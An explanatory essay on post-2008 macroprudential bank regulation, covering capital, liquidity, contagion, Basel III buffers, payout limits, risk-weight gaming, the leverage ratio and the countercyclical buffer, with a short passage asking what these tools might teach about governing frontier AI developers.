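# Macroprudential financial regulation as a model for governing AI when crises cannot be predicted

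## How banks fail, and what changed after 2008

Macroprudential regulation aims to keep the financial system as a whole working, while the older microprudential regulation aims to keep each firm sound. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, regulators relied almost entirely on microprudential regulation. Afterwards, governments and central banks added rules meant to keep the system working through shocks that nobody had forecast. Large banks must now fund more of their lending with their owners' money, undergo stress tests that simulate a recession, and write plans for how they could fail in an orderly way.

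Banking crises are common and expensive. Esho, Farag and Reynolds (2025), in *Bank regulation and supervision*, count more than 150 systemic banking crises since 1970. All three work for the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks. They cite one estimate that the median loss for a high-income country is about 35% of a year's GDP, added up over three years. Other estimates are higher.

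People who worry about advanced AI face a similar problem. They think something may go badly wrong but cannot say what or when. Whether they can learn from the banking tools depends on how much someone must foresee for each tool to work, and judging that requires knowing how a bank fails.

### A bank's balance sheet

A bank takes money from depositors, who may want it back tomorrow, and lends it to households and firms that will repay over years. Its balance sheet sets out what it owns (its assets) beside where the money came from. Some of that money the bank must repay (its liabilities), and the rest is capital. The two sides always add up to the same total. Here is a small invented bank:

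| What the bank owns | | Where the money came from | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and government bonds | £10 | Deposits and other borrowing | £95 |
| Loans | £90 | Capital | £5 |
| Total | £100 | Total | £100 |

Capital, or equity, is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners. It consists mainly of the money shareholders paid for their shares and the profits the bank kept. Farag, Harland and Nixon (2013), in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer, warn against the common phrase that banks "hold" capital or set it aside. The bank has used the owners' money along with the depositors' money, and the £5 is what would remain for the owners if the bank turned all its assets into cash at their stated value and repaid its debts.

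The owners' money matters because it takes losses first. Suppose borrowers default on £3 of loans. Assets fall to £97, the bank still owes £95, and the owners' stake shrinks to £2. Depositors lose nothing. If borrowers default on £6 instead, the bank owns £94 and owes £95, so it is insolvent. Esho and colleagues stress that equity absorbs a loss at once, without managers or supervisors having to decide whether or when it should. Some other instruments that count as capital, such as bonds that convert into shares, absorb losses only after a trigger or an official's decision. This difference matters a lot if the people in charge might not recognise a crisis in time.

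The invented bank has £20 of assets for every £1 of capital, so its leverage is 20. Regulators usually use the inverse, the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total exposure and is 5% here. High leverage raises the owners' returns in good years, since a 1% gain on the bank's assets is a 20% gain for them. But a 5% fall in the value of the assets leaves them with nothing.

Banks can cover expected losses by charging interest. In an example from Farag and colleagues, a bank that lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them to default can recover that loss by charging everyone a little over 5% interest. Capital, the main safeguard in banking, is for unexpected losses, which are by nature hard to predict.

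A bank can also fail when its loans are good. Suppose depositors at the invented bank ask for £30 on the same morning. The bank pays out its £10 of cash and bonds and must raise another £20 by selling loans. Buyers who know the bank is desperate pay less than the loans are worth, say 80p in the pound, so it has to sell £25 of them. It now owns £65 and owes £65, so its capital is gone, though no borrower has missed a payment. If it can't find a buyer, it defaults that day, whatever its loans are worth on paper.

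Running out of capital is a solvency problem and running out of cash is a liquidity problem. More capital helps with solvency. For liquidity, a bank needs assets that sell quickly and lenders who cannot or will not withdraw quickly. The example shows why the two problems are hard to separate in practice. Each can lead to the other, since doubts about a bank's capital are a good reason to withdraw cash from it. Covi and Škrinjarić (2025), in *Measuring the stability of the banking system*, modelled this feedback, in which banks' responses to shocks can make matters worse. According to *Beyond the sum of its parts*, a brief on the results for British banks from 2015 to 2024, the average chance of a bank defaulting within a year was 0.7%, and this amplification accounted for about a third of the default risk. These are model estimates and not a count of failures, so the finding that the share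 is large is more reliable than the exact figure.

### How one bank's trouble spreads

One bank's failure can spread to others through runs, forced asset sales and direct exposures.

A depositor who suspects that a bank owes more than it owns has good reason to withdraw early, because people at the front of the queue get all their money and people at the back may not. Deposit insurance reduces this motive for small savers; in Britain it covered £85,000 per person at each bank when Farag and colleagues wrote. It does much less for large lenders, such as other banks, which can decline to renew a short-term loan. Runs spread because lenders also pull out of firms that resemble the one in trouble. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers declared bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, creditors at once pulled back from Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs. Kress and Zhang (2024) point out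 in *The Macroprudential Myth* that none of those firms was among Lehman's thirty largest unsecured creditors. Investors ran because the firms looked like Lehman, which had bet heavily on commercial property and funded itself with short-term borrowing.

Forced sales can spread losses between firms that own similar assets, even if the firms have little else in common. A bank short of cash or capital sells what it can, the price drops, and everyone else who owns that sort of asset takes a loss, including banks that have never dealt with the seller. If the loss is heavy enough, they sell too. Even a reserve of easily sold assets can protect a bank less than expected, because it may include bonds issued by other banks. Farag and colleagues note that many regulators do not count such bonds as liquid for this reason.

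Direct exposures are simply debts. AIG, an American insurance group, had sold credit default swaps, contracts that promised to pay the buyer if mortgage assets lost value. When the housing bubble burst, the payments came due. According to Kress and Zhang, AIG owed $10 billion to six firms in early September 2008, including Goldman Sachs and Société Générale, and officials feared that those firms might fail too if AIG could not pay. The rescue eventually exceeded $182 billion.

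### Why a system of prudent banks can still break

Before 2008, regulators assumed that if each bank was sound, the system would be too. An example shows the problem with this. Suppose regulators require the invented bank to keep a leverage ratio of 5%, and it loses £1. It now has £99 of assets and £4 of capital, a ratio of about 4%. Its owners could restore the ratio with 95p of new money, but shareholders rarely provide it in a panic, so the bank shrinks instead. With £4 of capital it may own only £80 of assets, so the £1 loss leads it to sell £19 of assets and repay debt with the proceeds.

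For one bank this is prudent, and its supervisor would approve. But suppose many banks hold the same assets and do the same thing, and the price falls by 1% as a result. Each bank loses another 80p on the £80 it kept and must sell about £15 more to get back to 5%, which pushes the price down again. No bank has behaved recklessly since the first loss, because each is following a rule meant to keep it safe.

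Economists call this mistake the fallacy of composition, the assumption that what is true of each part must be true of the whole. Something like it happened in 2008, when banks sold assets and cut lending to protect their capital ratios. Kress and Zhang cite figures showing that new loans to large borrowers fell by 79% between mid-2007 and late 2008, though part of that fall must reflect firms that no longer wanted to borrow. They trace the regulators' error to two assumptions in microprudential models: that shocks come from outside the financial system, as a natural disaster does, and that an analyst can study one bank while holding everyone else's behaviour fixed. Both assumptions failed in 2008. The crisis grew out of subprime mortgages and the securities that financial firms had built on them, and the firms' reactions to one another spread the damage.

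In a boom, microprudential and macroprudential aims both favour more capital. They conflict in a downturn, as *Capital buffers and the micro-macro nexus* (Coelho and Restoy, 2024) explains. A supervisor responsible for individual banks will want to protect their stability, while an authority responsible for the whole system worries that banks will cut lending too far and deepen the slump. Both act through the total amount of capital a bank must have, and the bank responds to that total, so one authority can unintentionally undo the other's work.

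### The word "macroprudential"

The idea is older than the crisis. *The term "macroprudential"* (Clement, 2010) traces the word to work on international lending in the late 1970s at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks from Basel. Banks were then lending rapidly to developing countries. In June 1979 W. P. Cooke of the Bank of England chaired a meeting of the committee that later became the Basel Committee. According to the minutes, he remarked that microprudential problems could turn into "macro-prudential" ones. A Bank of England paper that October gave the example that growth in each bank's lending may look sustainable when growth in total lending is not.

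The word "macroprudential" then nearly disappeared. A working party used it seven times in a fourteen-page report to central bank governors, but the governors left it out of their public statement of April 1980, partly because some thought it might imply that supervisors had done an inadequate job. It seems to have first appeared in a public document in 1986. In 2000 Andrew Crockett, then head of the BIS, defined the microprudential aim as limiting the failure of individual institutions and the macroprudential aim as limiting the cost of financial distress to the economy. He also distinguished two things for the macroprudential regulator to watch: how risk builds up over time, as in a boom, and how it is spread across firms at a given moment because they own similar assets or owe one another money.

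The term "macroprudential" spread quickly after 2008. Fewer than twenty articles in English-language law journals had used it before then. In April 2009 the leaders of the G20 group of large economies promised to take account of macroprudential risks, and by 2015 about fifty jurisdictions had formally adopted macroprudential measures. Daniel Tarullo, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said that year that "we are all macroprudentialists now", but Kress and Zhang argue that most of the new rules are larger versions of the old microprudential ones.

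### Why nobody foresaw 2008

In November 2008 Queen Elizabeth II visited the London School of Economics and asked why nobody had noticed that the credit crunch was coming. After a forum at the British Academy, Besley and Hennessy (2009) sent her a reply, *The Global Financial Crisis*. They wrote that many people had foreseen a crisis, but nobody had foreseen its exact form, timing or ferocity. The Bank for International Settlements had said repeatedly that markets did not seem to be pricing risk properly, and the Bank of England had published many warnings.

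Their explanation is partly technical. One large British bank reputedly employed 4,000 risk managers, but risk managers mostly studied slices of financial activity. The financial and economic models of the time were adequate for small, short-term risks, but few were any use for analysing a general breakdown. The rest concerns people and institutions. Credit was cheap, tax revenues were high, and hardly anyone wanted to believe that well-paid bankers with fine reputations had misjudged the risks. Many officials also thought it better to clean up after a bubble than to burst one, since the American economy had come through the dot-com crash with little harm. No single authority had power over the imbalances as a whole.

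Besley and Hennessy summed this up as "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people". That description is generous to those involved. The forum included serving officials from the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, which then supervised British banks, and a collective failure is easier to admit than an individual one. Claudio Borio, an economist at the BIS, argues more bluntly that crises are "not an act of God" but the result of systematic distortions in how people perceive and respond to risk. If he is right, an authority might learn to recognise these distortions as they grow, even if it could never predict the date of a crash.

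### Resilience in place of forecasts

One response to the 2008 crisis was to try to foresee the next one. Besley and Hennessy ended their letter by suggesting that British institutions develop a shared capacity for horizon-scanning. The British Academy's *Financial and economic horizon-scanning* covers a second forum, held that December, on whether this was achievable. International regulators put their main effort into making banks more resilient. The stated objective of *Basel III* (2010), the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's new global standard for bank capital, is a banking sector that can absorb shocks "whatever the source". The Committee gave "the unpredictable nature of future crises" as one reason for every country to act, including those the 2008 crisis had reached only indirectly.

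The Committee took the same view of 2008, focusing less on what triggered the crisis than on the condition of the banks when it came. They had too much leverage, the amount and quality of their capital had eroded, and many had too few liquid assets. Banks in that state would presumably have struggled with other shocks as well.

Events since the crisis give this approach some support. Esho and colleagues list 15 episodes of market stress in that time, including the Swiss central bank's abrupt decision in January 2015 to stop holding down its currency, the pandemic in March 2020, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the tariff announcements of April 2025. They judge that most came from outside the financial system, and offer the list as evidence that nobody can predict such events. The list is good evidence that surprises are frequent, but weaker evidence that forecasting is useless, because a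 warning that people heed may prevent an episode that would otherwise have been listed.

Resilience still requires some foresight. Somebody has to decide how big a loss banks should be able to survive, which is a guess about the future, though a more modest one than predicting the cause and date of a crisis. The source of the shock matters too. If danger builds up inside the financial system, as Borio thinks, an authority can hope to watch it grow and ask for more protection in time. Protection against a pandemic or a war has to be in place beforehand.

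In AI, the closest counterparts to large banks are the frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. They run evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves, and several publish safety frameworks that set out the safeguards required at each level of capability. These frameworks depend on somebody noticing that a model has reached a given level, and there are reasons to expect this to happen late. Testers look for the abilities they have thought of, and when they fail to draw out a dangerous one, the model may lack it or they may have asked in the wrong way. Customers then connect the model to tools and data that the testers never had. Each developer also examines mainly its own models, but some harms might arise only when thousands of organisations rely on the same model at once. Risk managers in 2007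 similarly studied their own slices of a system in which everyone owned similar assets. General warnings about AI are common, as they were about credit before 2008, but they don't give developers or regulators the idea of timing they need to choose when to act.

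## Standing capital buffers in banking

A standing buffer is a margin of protection that a firm keeps at all times, regardless of current views about the risks, and may draw down in a shock. Regulators require banks to hold this margin as capital even in good years, so it is already there when a pandemic or war arrives.

### How equity absorbs a loss

A hypothetical bank has £100 of assets, funded by £6 of equity and £94 from depositors and other lenders. Its leverage ratio, equity divided by assets, is 6%. Regulators also use a ratio that accounts for some assets being riskier than others. They multiply each asset by a risk weight, a percentage that reflects its estimated riskiness, and add up the results to get the bank's risk-weighted assets. If the bank owns £20 of government bonds with a weight of 0%, £60 of mortgages with a weight of 50% and £20 of business loans with a weight of 100%,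 its risk-weighted assets are £50, and its equity is 12% of that.

Now borrowers default on £2 of mortgages, and later on another £5, and the bank makes no profit in between.

| | At the start | After losing £2 | After losing another £5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | £100 | £98 | £93 |
| Owed to depositors and lenders | £94 | £94 | £94 |
| Equity | £6 | £4 | –£1 |
| Risk-weighted assets | £50 | £49 | £46.50 |
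| Leverage ratio | 6% | 4.1% | below zero |
| Equity as a share of risk-weighted assets | 12% | 8.2% | below zero |

The owners absorb the first loss, and the second leaves the bank insolvent.

The bank's equity would also have fallen to £4 if it had lost the first £2 to a rogue trader, a court fine or a cyberattack. Only the size of the loss matters, and regulators still have to guess that size when they set the requirement.

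A fall in an asset's value reduces a bank's equity only once the bank's accounts record it, and accounts can lag behind events. If a bank intends to hold a bond until it matures, accounting rules generally let it keep recording the bond at about the price it paid, even after the market price has dropped. The bank can then report healthy equity that a forced sale would mostly wipe out.

### The Basel III stack

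Basel III sets capital requirements for banks in layers. Countries write these into their own law and may require more. The layers below all consist of common equity tier 1 (CET1), the highest-quality capital, which is mainly shareholders' money and retained profits. The figures come from the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*.

| Layer | CET1 as a share of risk-weighted assets | Who must have it |
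|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 4.5% | Every bank, at all times |
| Capital conservation buffer | 2.5% | Every bank, outside periods of stress |
| Systemic surcharge | 1% to 3.5% | Banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide |
| Countercyclical buffer | 0% to 2.5% | Banks lending in countries where the authorities have switched it on, usually in a boom |

Banks must meet two broader minimums in addition to the 4.5%. Tier 1 capital, which adds instruments such as perpetual bonds on which a bank may stop paying interest, must be at least 6% of risk-weighted assets. Total capital, which also includes some long-term debt that takes losses if the bank fails, must be at least 8%. A bank can meet the extra 3.5 points with these cheaper instruments or with more CET1.

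The surcharge rises in steps of 1%, 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 3.5%, based on a score of the bank's importance to the global financial system. No bank was in the top step when the Committee designed the scheme. If one ever reaches it, the Committee will add another step at 4.5%, so that banks always face a higher surcharge for becoming more important. A bank that moves up a step has twelve months to meet the higher requirement, while one that moves down normally has its surcharge reduced at once. Countries also set surcharges for banks that are important mainly at home, and a bank subject to both meets whichever is higher.

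A bank on the 2.5% step therefore needs CET1 of 9.5% before any countercyclical buffer. Supervisors often require more capital for risks that the standard calculation misses or covers badly. Coelho and Restoy's examples include heavy lending to a few borrowers and losses from changes in interest rates.

### Limits on dividends and bonuses

A bank that breaches its minimum capital requirement can threaten its own survival, but falling into the buffer is supposed to be tolerable. This makes the penalty for using the buffer hard to set. Banks would run their buffers down in good years to win business if there were no penalty, but a harsh one would lead them to treat the buffer as a higher minimum and never touch it.

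The Basel Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum* deals with this by restricting what a bank pays out and leaving its business alone. A bank inside its buffer can go on lending and trading as before. It loses, in steps, the freedom to pay dividends, buy back its own shares, award discretionary bonuses and make discretionary payments on its other Tier 1 instruments. These are the steps for a bank with no surcharge and no countercyclical buffer:

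| CET1 ratio | Share of earnings the bank must keep | Share it may pay out |
|---|---|---|
| Above 7% | None | All |
| 6.375% to 7% | 40% | 60% |
| 5.75% to 6.375% | 60% | 40% |
| 5.125% to 5.75% | 80% | 20% |
| 4.5% to 5.125% | 100% | None |

Earnings here means distributable profit before any of these payouts. A bank in its buffer that has made no profit cannot make net payouts, though a bank can exceed its limit by raising the excess from private investors. Surcharges and countercyclical buffers widen the buffer and each of its steps. For a bank with a 2.5% surcharge, the buffer is five percentage points wide, each step covers 1.25 points, and the restrictions begin at 9.5%.

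After its first loss the invented bank has a CET1 ratio of 8.2%, which is above 7%, but how much it can pay out depends on its other capital. If it has none, its equity must also cover the 8% minimum for total capital. That leaves only 0.2 percentage points for the buffer, so the bank can pay out nothing. If it has issued about £1.70 of the cheaper instruments, in the right mix, its buffer is full and doesn't limit payouts.

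The payout limit depends on the bank's capital ratio before the payout. On a stricter reading, a bank just above the top of the buffer could pay out only the capital it held above that line, while a bank just below it could pay out 60% of its earnings. The Committee rejected that reading because it would have turned the top of the buffer into a minimum, whereas the Committee expects banks to fall into the buffer range from time to time.

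Under the Basel Committee's rules, a bank that has run down its buffer may not use predictions of recovery to justify generous payouts, because its depositors would bear the cost if the recovery never came. Nor may it pay dividends to show the market that it is strong, because other banks might feel they had to do the same, and the whole system would then be paying out money when it most needed to keep it.

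### How much capital banks have

According to regulatory filings, American banks had about $486 billion of common equity and $10.1 trillion of assets at the end of 2006, so equity was about 4.8% of assets. At the end of 2024 they had $2.1 trillion of CET1 and $23.6 trillion of assets, or about 8.9%. After inflation, assets had grown by a little over half and equity had nearly tripled. The definitions of equity at the two dates differ, but the increase is too large for that to explain.

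A 5% fall in the value of the banks' assets would have wiped out all their equity in 2006, but would have left them with more than two-fifths of it in 2024. These figures are averages, and a crisis can start at a bank with much less equity than average relative to its assets.

At the end of 2025, 32 large banks together held CET1 capital equal to 12.8% of their risk-weighted assets, down from 13.2% a year earlier but in line with the past decade (Federal Reserve, 2026).

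### How much is enough

Official estimates of the best level of capital compare two effects on the economy. More capital should make banking crises rarer or milder. It also raises banks' funding costs, so they charge more for loans and the economy produces a little less each year. An extra percentage point of capital is worth having if

*fall in the yearly chance of a crisis × cost of a crisis > yearly output lost.*

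In its original 2010 assessment, the Basel Committee estimated that each extra percentage point of capital reduces yearly output by about 0.09% of GDP. The median estimate of a crisis's total cost, added up over the years, was 63% of a year's GDP. An extra point is therefore worth its cost if it cuts the yearly chance of a crisis by about 0.14 percentage points, say from 4% to 3.86%. But among studies that assume the economy eventually returns to its old path, the median cost was only 19%, so the extra point would have to cut the chance by nearly half a percentage point. Much of the disagreement about bank capital is over whether economies ever fully recover from a crisis.

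The Basel Committee's 2019 *Literature review on the costs and benefits of bank capital* reports that later research found net benefits over a wide range of capital levels, with a best level similar to the original estimate or higher. *Optimal capital ratios for banks in the euro area*, a paper from the Dutch government's economic research institute CPB, cites studies of Britain, the United States and the euro area with estimates between about 10% and 25%. The paper's own estimates range from 8% in Belgium to 27% in Cyprus, and are higher where the economy is less resilient and banks find it harder to raise capital.

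In 2015 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee set a benchmark for Tier 1 capital across the banking system of about 14% of risk-weighted assets. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* acknowledges that this was lower than other estimates, in many cases much lower. The committee had assumed that failing banks could be wound down in an orderly way, that supervision would be effective, and that it would actively use the countercyclical buffer. Without those judgements its figure would have been "materially higher". The right size for a buffer therefore depends partly on how well these other safeguards work, which nobody can fully test until a crisis comes. In December 2025 the committee lowered the benchmark to around 13%, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2025).

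### Whether capital prevents crises

The break-even sum above counts only the benefit of making crises rarer. The longest historical study finds little sign that capital does this.

*Bank Capital Redux* (Jordà, Richter, Schularick and Taylor, 2021) uses the balance sheets of banking systems in 17 advanced economies from 1870 to the 2010s, a period in which capital fell from around 30% of total assets to less than 10%. A country's capital ratio did not help to predict a financial crisis there in the following years, either over the whole period or after the Second World War. Crises were somewhat more likely where banks relied more on non-deposit funding or lent more relative to their deposits, but the best predictor was rapid growth in lending.

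Capital did matter once a crisis had begun. The four found that in recessions that came with financial crises, economies recovered much faster and lending revived sooner if banks had entered the crisis with more capital.

The finding that capital doesn't prevent crises is weaker than it sounds. Investors and supervisors may demand more capital from banks they already think are risky, which would hide any protective effect. National averages could also conceal a few thinly capitalised banks that set off a panic. Capital ratios in the sample also differed between countries for many reasons, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if a government doubled them. The finding on recoveries faces some of the same doubts, but it has a plausible mechanism, since a bank that still has capital after its losses has less need to shrink.

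If these findings are right, a capital buffer helps mainly in the years after a shock. This suits an authority that can't predict crises and doesn't need the buffer to prevent them. It also means that a country with well-capitalised banks should still expect crises, so a new crisis would be poor evidence that the buffers had failed.

### Buffers that banks will not use

Faster recovery depends on banks being willing to let their capital ratios fall. The pandemic was the first big test of this after Basel III, and the results were discouraging. In March 2020 supervisors in many countries publicly encouraged banks to use their buffers to keep lending. *Caution: do not cross!* (Couaillier, Lo Duca and colleagues, 2022) used records of individual loans in the euro area to compare banks that had plenty of capital above their buffers with banks that had little, allowing for government support to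 firms. The banks close to their buffers cut lending relative to the others. Firms that depended on them could not fully replace the credit elsewhere and employed fewer people as a result.

A cautious bank manager will keep some capital above the buffer and protect that margin by lending less. Shareholders dislike losing dividends, and a bank that stops paying interest on its perpetual bonds may find the next ones expensive to sell. The restrictions also begin more abruptly than the Basel Committee's language suggests. It describes the constraints at the top of the range as minimal, but under its table a bank faces no restriction at a capital ratio of 7.1% and must keep 40% of its earnings at 6.9%. The bank also doesn't know how long it will have to rebuild the buffer, because supervisors can set a time limit case by case.

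The evidence from 2020 is limited because governments guaranteed loans and paid wages, so banks never took the losses that many people feared, and very few had to enter their buffers. Managers facing heavy losses might have no choice but to use them. Regulators are still worried, and PwC's *FPC publishes bank capital review* (2025) lists making buffers more usable among the Bank of England's priorities for further work. One way to get around banks' reluctance to use buffers is to lower the requirement itself in a crisis, as authorities do when they release a countercyclical buffer.

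### Risk weights and how banks game them

A bank can improve its capital ratio by raising capital or by reducing its risk-weighted assets on paper. With their supervisor's approval, large banks may use internal models to estimate many of their own risk weights. Suppose the invented bank's model gives its mortgages a weight of 20% instead of the standard 50%. Its risk-weighted assets fall from £50 to £32 and its capital ratio rises from 12% to nearly 19%, although it still has the same £6 of equity and the same borrowers.

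Some of these differences are justified, since a bank with careful borrowers should have lower weights than one with reckless borrowers. In 2013 the Basel Committee published an exercise in which 32 large banks assessed the same borrowers. It attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights to real differences in their assets. The rest came from differences in practice, which could shift a bank's reported capital ratio by as much as two percentage points either side of a 10% benchmark, though for most banks the effect was under one point.

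In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) found signs that banks understated risk deliberately. They studied German loans around the time when some banks switched to their own risk models. These banks reported less risk than their loans turned out to have, and those that stood to gain more by under-reporting did more of it. They also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests they knew those loans were riskier than reported.

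Basel III addresses this with an output floor. A bank that uses models must also calculate its risk-weighted assets with the standard weights, and the total it uses for its capital ratios cannot be lower than 72.5% of that standard figure. In an example from the Basel Committee, a bank has risk-weighted assets of 76 under its own approaches and 140 under the standard ones, so the floor raises its total to 101.5. If the bank had capital of 8, its capital ratio would fall from 10.5% to 7.9%. The Committee's timetable raises the floor from 50% in 2023 to 72.5% in 2028.

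The floor limits the gaming but doesn't end it. For the invented bank, 72.5% of the standard £50 is £36.25, which lowers its ratio from nearly 19% to about 16.5%, compared with 12% under the standard weights. A bank with aggressive models can still keep a discount of up to 27.5%. The standard weights are also estimates, set by regulators, and though they are less favourable to banks, they can be wrong for every bank at once.

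### Haldane's case for simple rules

A risk weight is a forecast of how likely one kind of asset is to lose value compared with another. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's director for financial stability, thought regulators were bad at such forecasts and should make fewer of them. In *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), a speech he wrote with his colleague Vasileios Madouros, he observed that catching a frisbee is a hard physics problem, but dogs manage it with a simple rule, running at a speed that keeps the angle of their gaze roughly constant. He thought regulation had gone in the wrong direction, as the Basel agreements grew from 30 pages in the first to 347 in the second and 616 in the third.

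Haldane's argument rests on the difference between risk, where you know the odds, and uncertainty, where you don't. If you know the odds, a detailed formula that uses all the information should do best. If you have to estimate them from a short history, the formula also fits the accidents of that history, and a crude rule may do better because it relies on fewer estimates. In his investment example, the textbook method for dividing money among 25 assets needs about 250 years of data before it reliably beats splitting the money equally. Banking crises are much rarer than monthly share returns, and the data on modern banks go back only a few decades.

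He also reported that, among about 100 of the world's largest banks at the end of 2006, the simple leverage ratio distinguished banks that later failed or needed rescuing from survivors better than the risk-weighted ratio did. This evidence comes from only one crisis, which began in mortgage securities that regulators had given very low risk weights. A crisis that began in assets with high weights might have favoured the risk-weighted ratio.

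The main objection to simple ratios is that banks will respond to them by taking more risk. The leverage ratio counts a government bond and a business loan equally, but the loan pays more interest. If the example bank sells its £20 of bonds to make business loans, its leverage ratio stays at 6%, but its risk-weighted assets rise from £50 to £70 and its risk-weighted ratio falls from 12% to 8.6%. A regulator looking only at leverage would see no change, though the bank is now much more likely to fail.

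*The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability* (Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang, 2017) found that European banks constrained by a leverage ratio took modestly more risk, but that the extra capital more than made up for it. This is reassuring about a leverage ratio used alongside risk weights, which is the case the paper studied. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if regulators abolished risk weights, because banks would then have much more room to take risk.

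Basel III requires banks to meet both a leverage ratio and risk-weighted capital requirements. A bank's Tier 1 capital must be at least 3% of its total exposure, and the bank is limited by whichever requirement is higher. For a bank with no surcharge, the Tier 1 minimum and the conservation buffer together come to 8.5% of risk-weighted assets. If its average risk weight is below about 35%, this is less than 3% of total assets, so the leverage ratio sets the limit and the bank can't lower its required capital further by understating risks. Above that level, the risk weights discourage it from swapping bonds for risky loans. I think Haldane's critics are right that a simple ratio isn't enough by itself, but his argument does explain why a system built on estimates needs one as a backstop.

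### What makes a good standing buffer

Banking suggests four properties to look for in a standing buffer, whatever the industry.

A bank's capital buffer should be in place before a shock, because banks can seldom raise new capital in a panic. A rule that tells firms to build protection once danger appears works only if someone sees the danger coming and is believed.

A buffer should also work whatever causes the crisis. Equity does this well, since it covers losses from fraud, war and bad mortgages equally. It helps less against harms that don't first appear as a loss of value, such as a run, which is why regulators also require liquid assets.

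An outsider has to be able to measure a buffer, or the firm will be tempted to overstate it. Capital is measured in money, and banks still found ways to raise their capital ratios without adding capital. A buffer with no natural unit would presumably be easier to fake.

Finally, the firm must be able to use its buffer and expect to survive doing so. Regulators have found this the hardest property to secure. Basel III allows banks to run down their buffers, but in 2020 the banks closest to needing to do so cut their lending instead.

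## The countercyclical capital buffer

The countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB) is the part of Basel III's capital requirements that authorities raise in a boom, when banks are profitable and can build capital cheaply, and release in a downturn.

Suppose a bank has a CET1 ratio of 9.5% in a country with a CCyB of 2%, and meets its Tier 1 and total capital minimums with cheaper instruments. The CCyB, the 4.5% CET1 minimum and the 2.5% conservation buffer add up to 9%, and the bank faces limits on dividends and bonuses if its ratio falls below that. Losses then cut its ratio to 8.5%, and its managers may lend less to escape the limits. If the authorities reduce the CCyB to zero, the limits apply only below 7%, and the bank is 1.5 percentage points above that threshold without having raised any capital.

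The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) says the buffer's main aim is to keep credit flowing when stress follows a period of excessive lending. A higher requirement may also slow the boom by making loans more expensive, but the Committee considers this a side benefit. Authorities announce increases up to twelve months ahead, while cuts take effect at once. A bank that lends in several countries applies the average of their rates, weighted by how much it lends to borrowers in each. If 60% of its lending is in a country with a 2% rate and the rest is in countries at zero, its own rate is 1.2%.

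To raise the rate in time, somebody has to notice the boom while it is happening.

### From credit growth to a buffer rate

The Committee's indicator is the credit-to-GDP gap, which compares how much an economy has borrowed with its own past. The calculation has three steps.

The first is the ratio of credit to a year's GDP:

*ratio = credit ÷ GDP × 100.*

Credit here means everything that households and non-financial firms owe, whoever lent it, because banks can suffer from a boom that other lenders financed.

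The second step subtracts a long-run trend:

*gap = ratio − trend.*

Economies tend to borrow more relative to their income as their financial systems develop, and the trend allows for that. The Committee calculates it with the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a standard method for drawing a smooth line through uneven data. A parameter called lambda sets how smooth the line is. Economists usually set it to 1,600 for business cycles, but credit cycles last much longer, so the Committee chose 400,000, which makes the line bend only slowly when borrowing surges. The trend for each quarter uses only data up to that quarter, because officials at the time would have had no later data.

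The third step turns the gap into a suggested buffer rate, which the Committee calls the guide. The guide is zero if the gap is 2 percentage points or less and 2.5% if the gap is 10 points or more. In between it rises in a straight line:

*guide = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8.*

A gap of 6 points is halfway between 2 and 10, so the guide is half the maximum, 1.25%. The Committee published British data that show how the guide would have moved before and during the 2008 crisis:

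| Quarter | Ratio | Trend | Gap | Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2003 (Q4) | 120.2 | 120.4 | –0.2 | 0% |
| Mid-2004 (Q3) | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| Early 2006 (Q1) | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.3% |
| Mid-2006 (Q3) | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| Early 2009 (Q1) | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

The guide would have started to rise three years before the crisis and reached its maximum in the third quarter of 2006. With a year's notice, banks would have had to meet the full rate in the third quarter of 2007, the quarter in which the Committee dates the start of Britain's crisis. If the authority had acted even slightly later, the full rate would have taken effect after the crisis began.

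The Committee compared the gap with several other indicators. Property and share prices also rose above trend before crises, but they fell back well before the crises began, so an authority following them would have released the buffer too early. Bank profits worked as an indicator in some countries but not others. Low loan losses did not help because they look the same in mild and extreme upswings. Credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, did well in the period before 2007, but in the United States they would have made the episode around the 2001 recession look worse than the banking troubles of the late 1980s and early 1990s.

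The Committee also used history to set the thresholds of 2 and 10. It wanted the lower one to be crossed two or three years before a crisis but not in normal times, and the upper one to be low enough for the buffer to be full before the worst crises. It tested them on 24 past crises. Choosing thresholds this way makes their record look better than it would on future crises.

### Guided discretion and the faults of the gap

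The Committee meant the formula to inform the rate, not to set it by itself. Each authority must calculate and publish the guide, but may set a different rate if it explains why. It should review the evidence at least every quarter and check the gap against other signs, such as asset prices, funding costs and surveys of lending conditions. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) calls this approach "guided discretion", and the discretion matters because the gap has known faults.

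One weakness of the credit-to-GDP gap is that it measures domestic borrowing, so it can miss a crisis that starts abroad. In the year before the crisis reached Germany in 2007, the German gap averaged about –11 points, so the buffer guide was zero. German credit was subdued, but German banks had invested in the American mortgage boom. The Basel Committee attributed six of the 24 crises it studied to international exposures, and the average gap in the year before them was 2.7 points, enough for a buffer of about 0.2%. The rule that each bank applies the rates of the countries it lends to helps a little. The American gap was above 10 points before the crisis, so a German bank would have needed more capital for its American lending, but only in proportion to that lending.

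The gap is also a bad guide for deciding when to release the buffer. In early 2009, when British banks were in deep trouble, the gap was more than twice its mid-2006 level because borrowing was still growing and GDP had begun to fall, both of which raise the ratio. An authority that followed the formula would have kept the requirement at its maximum through the worst of the slump. The Committee warned about this and told authorities to rely on market signs of stress when they need to act quickly.

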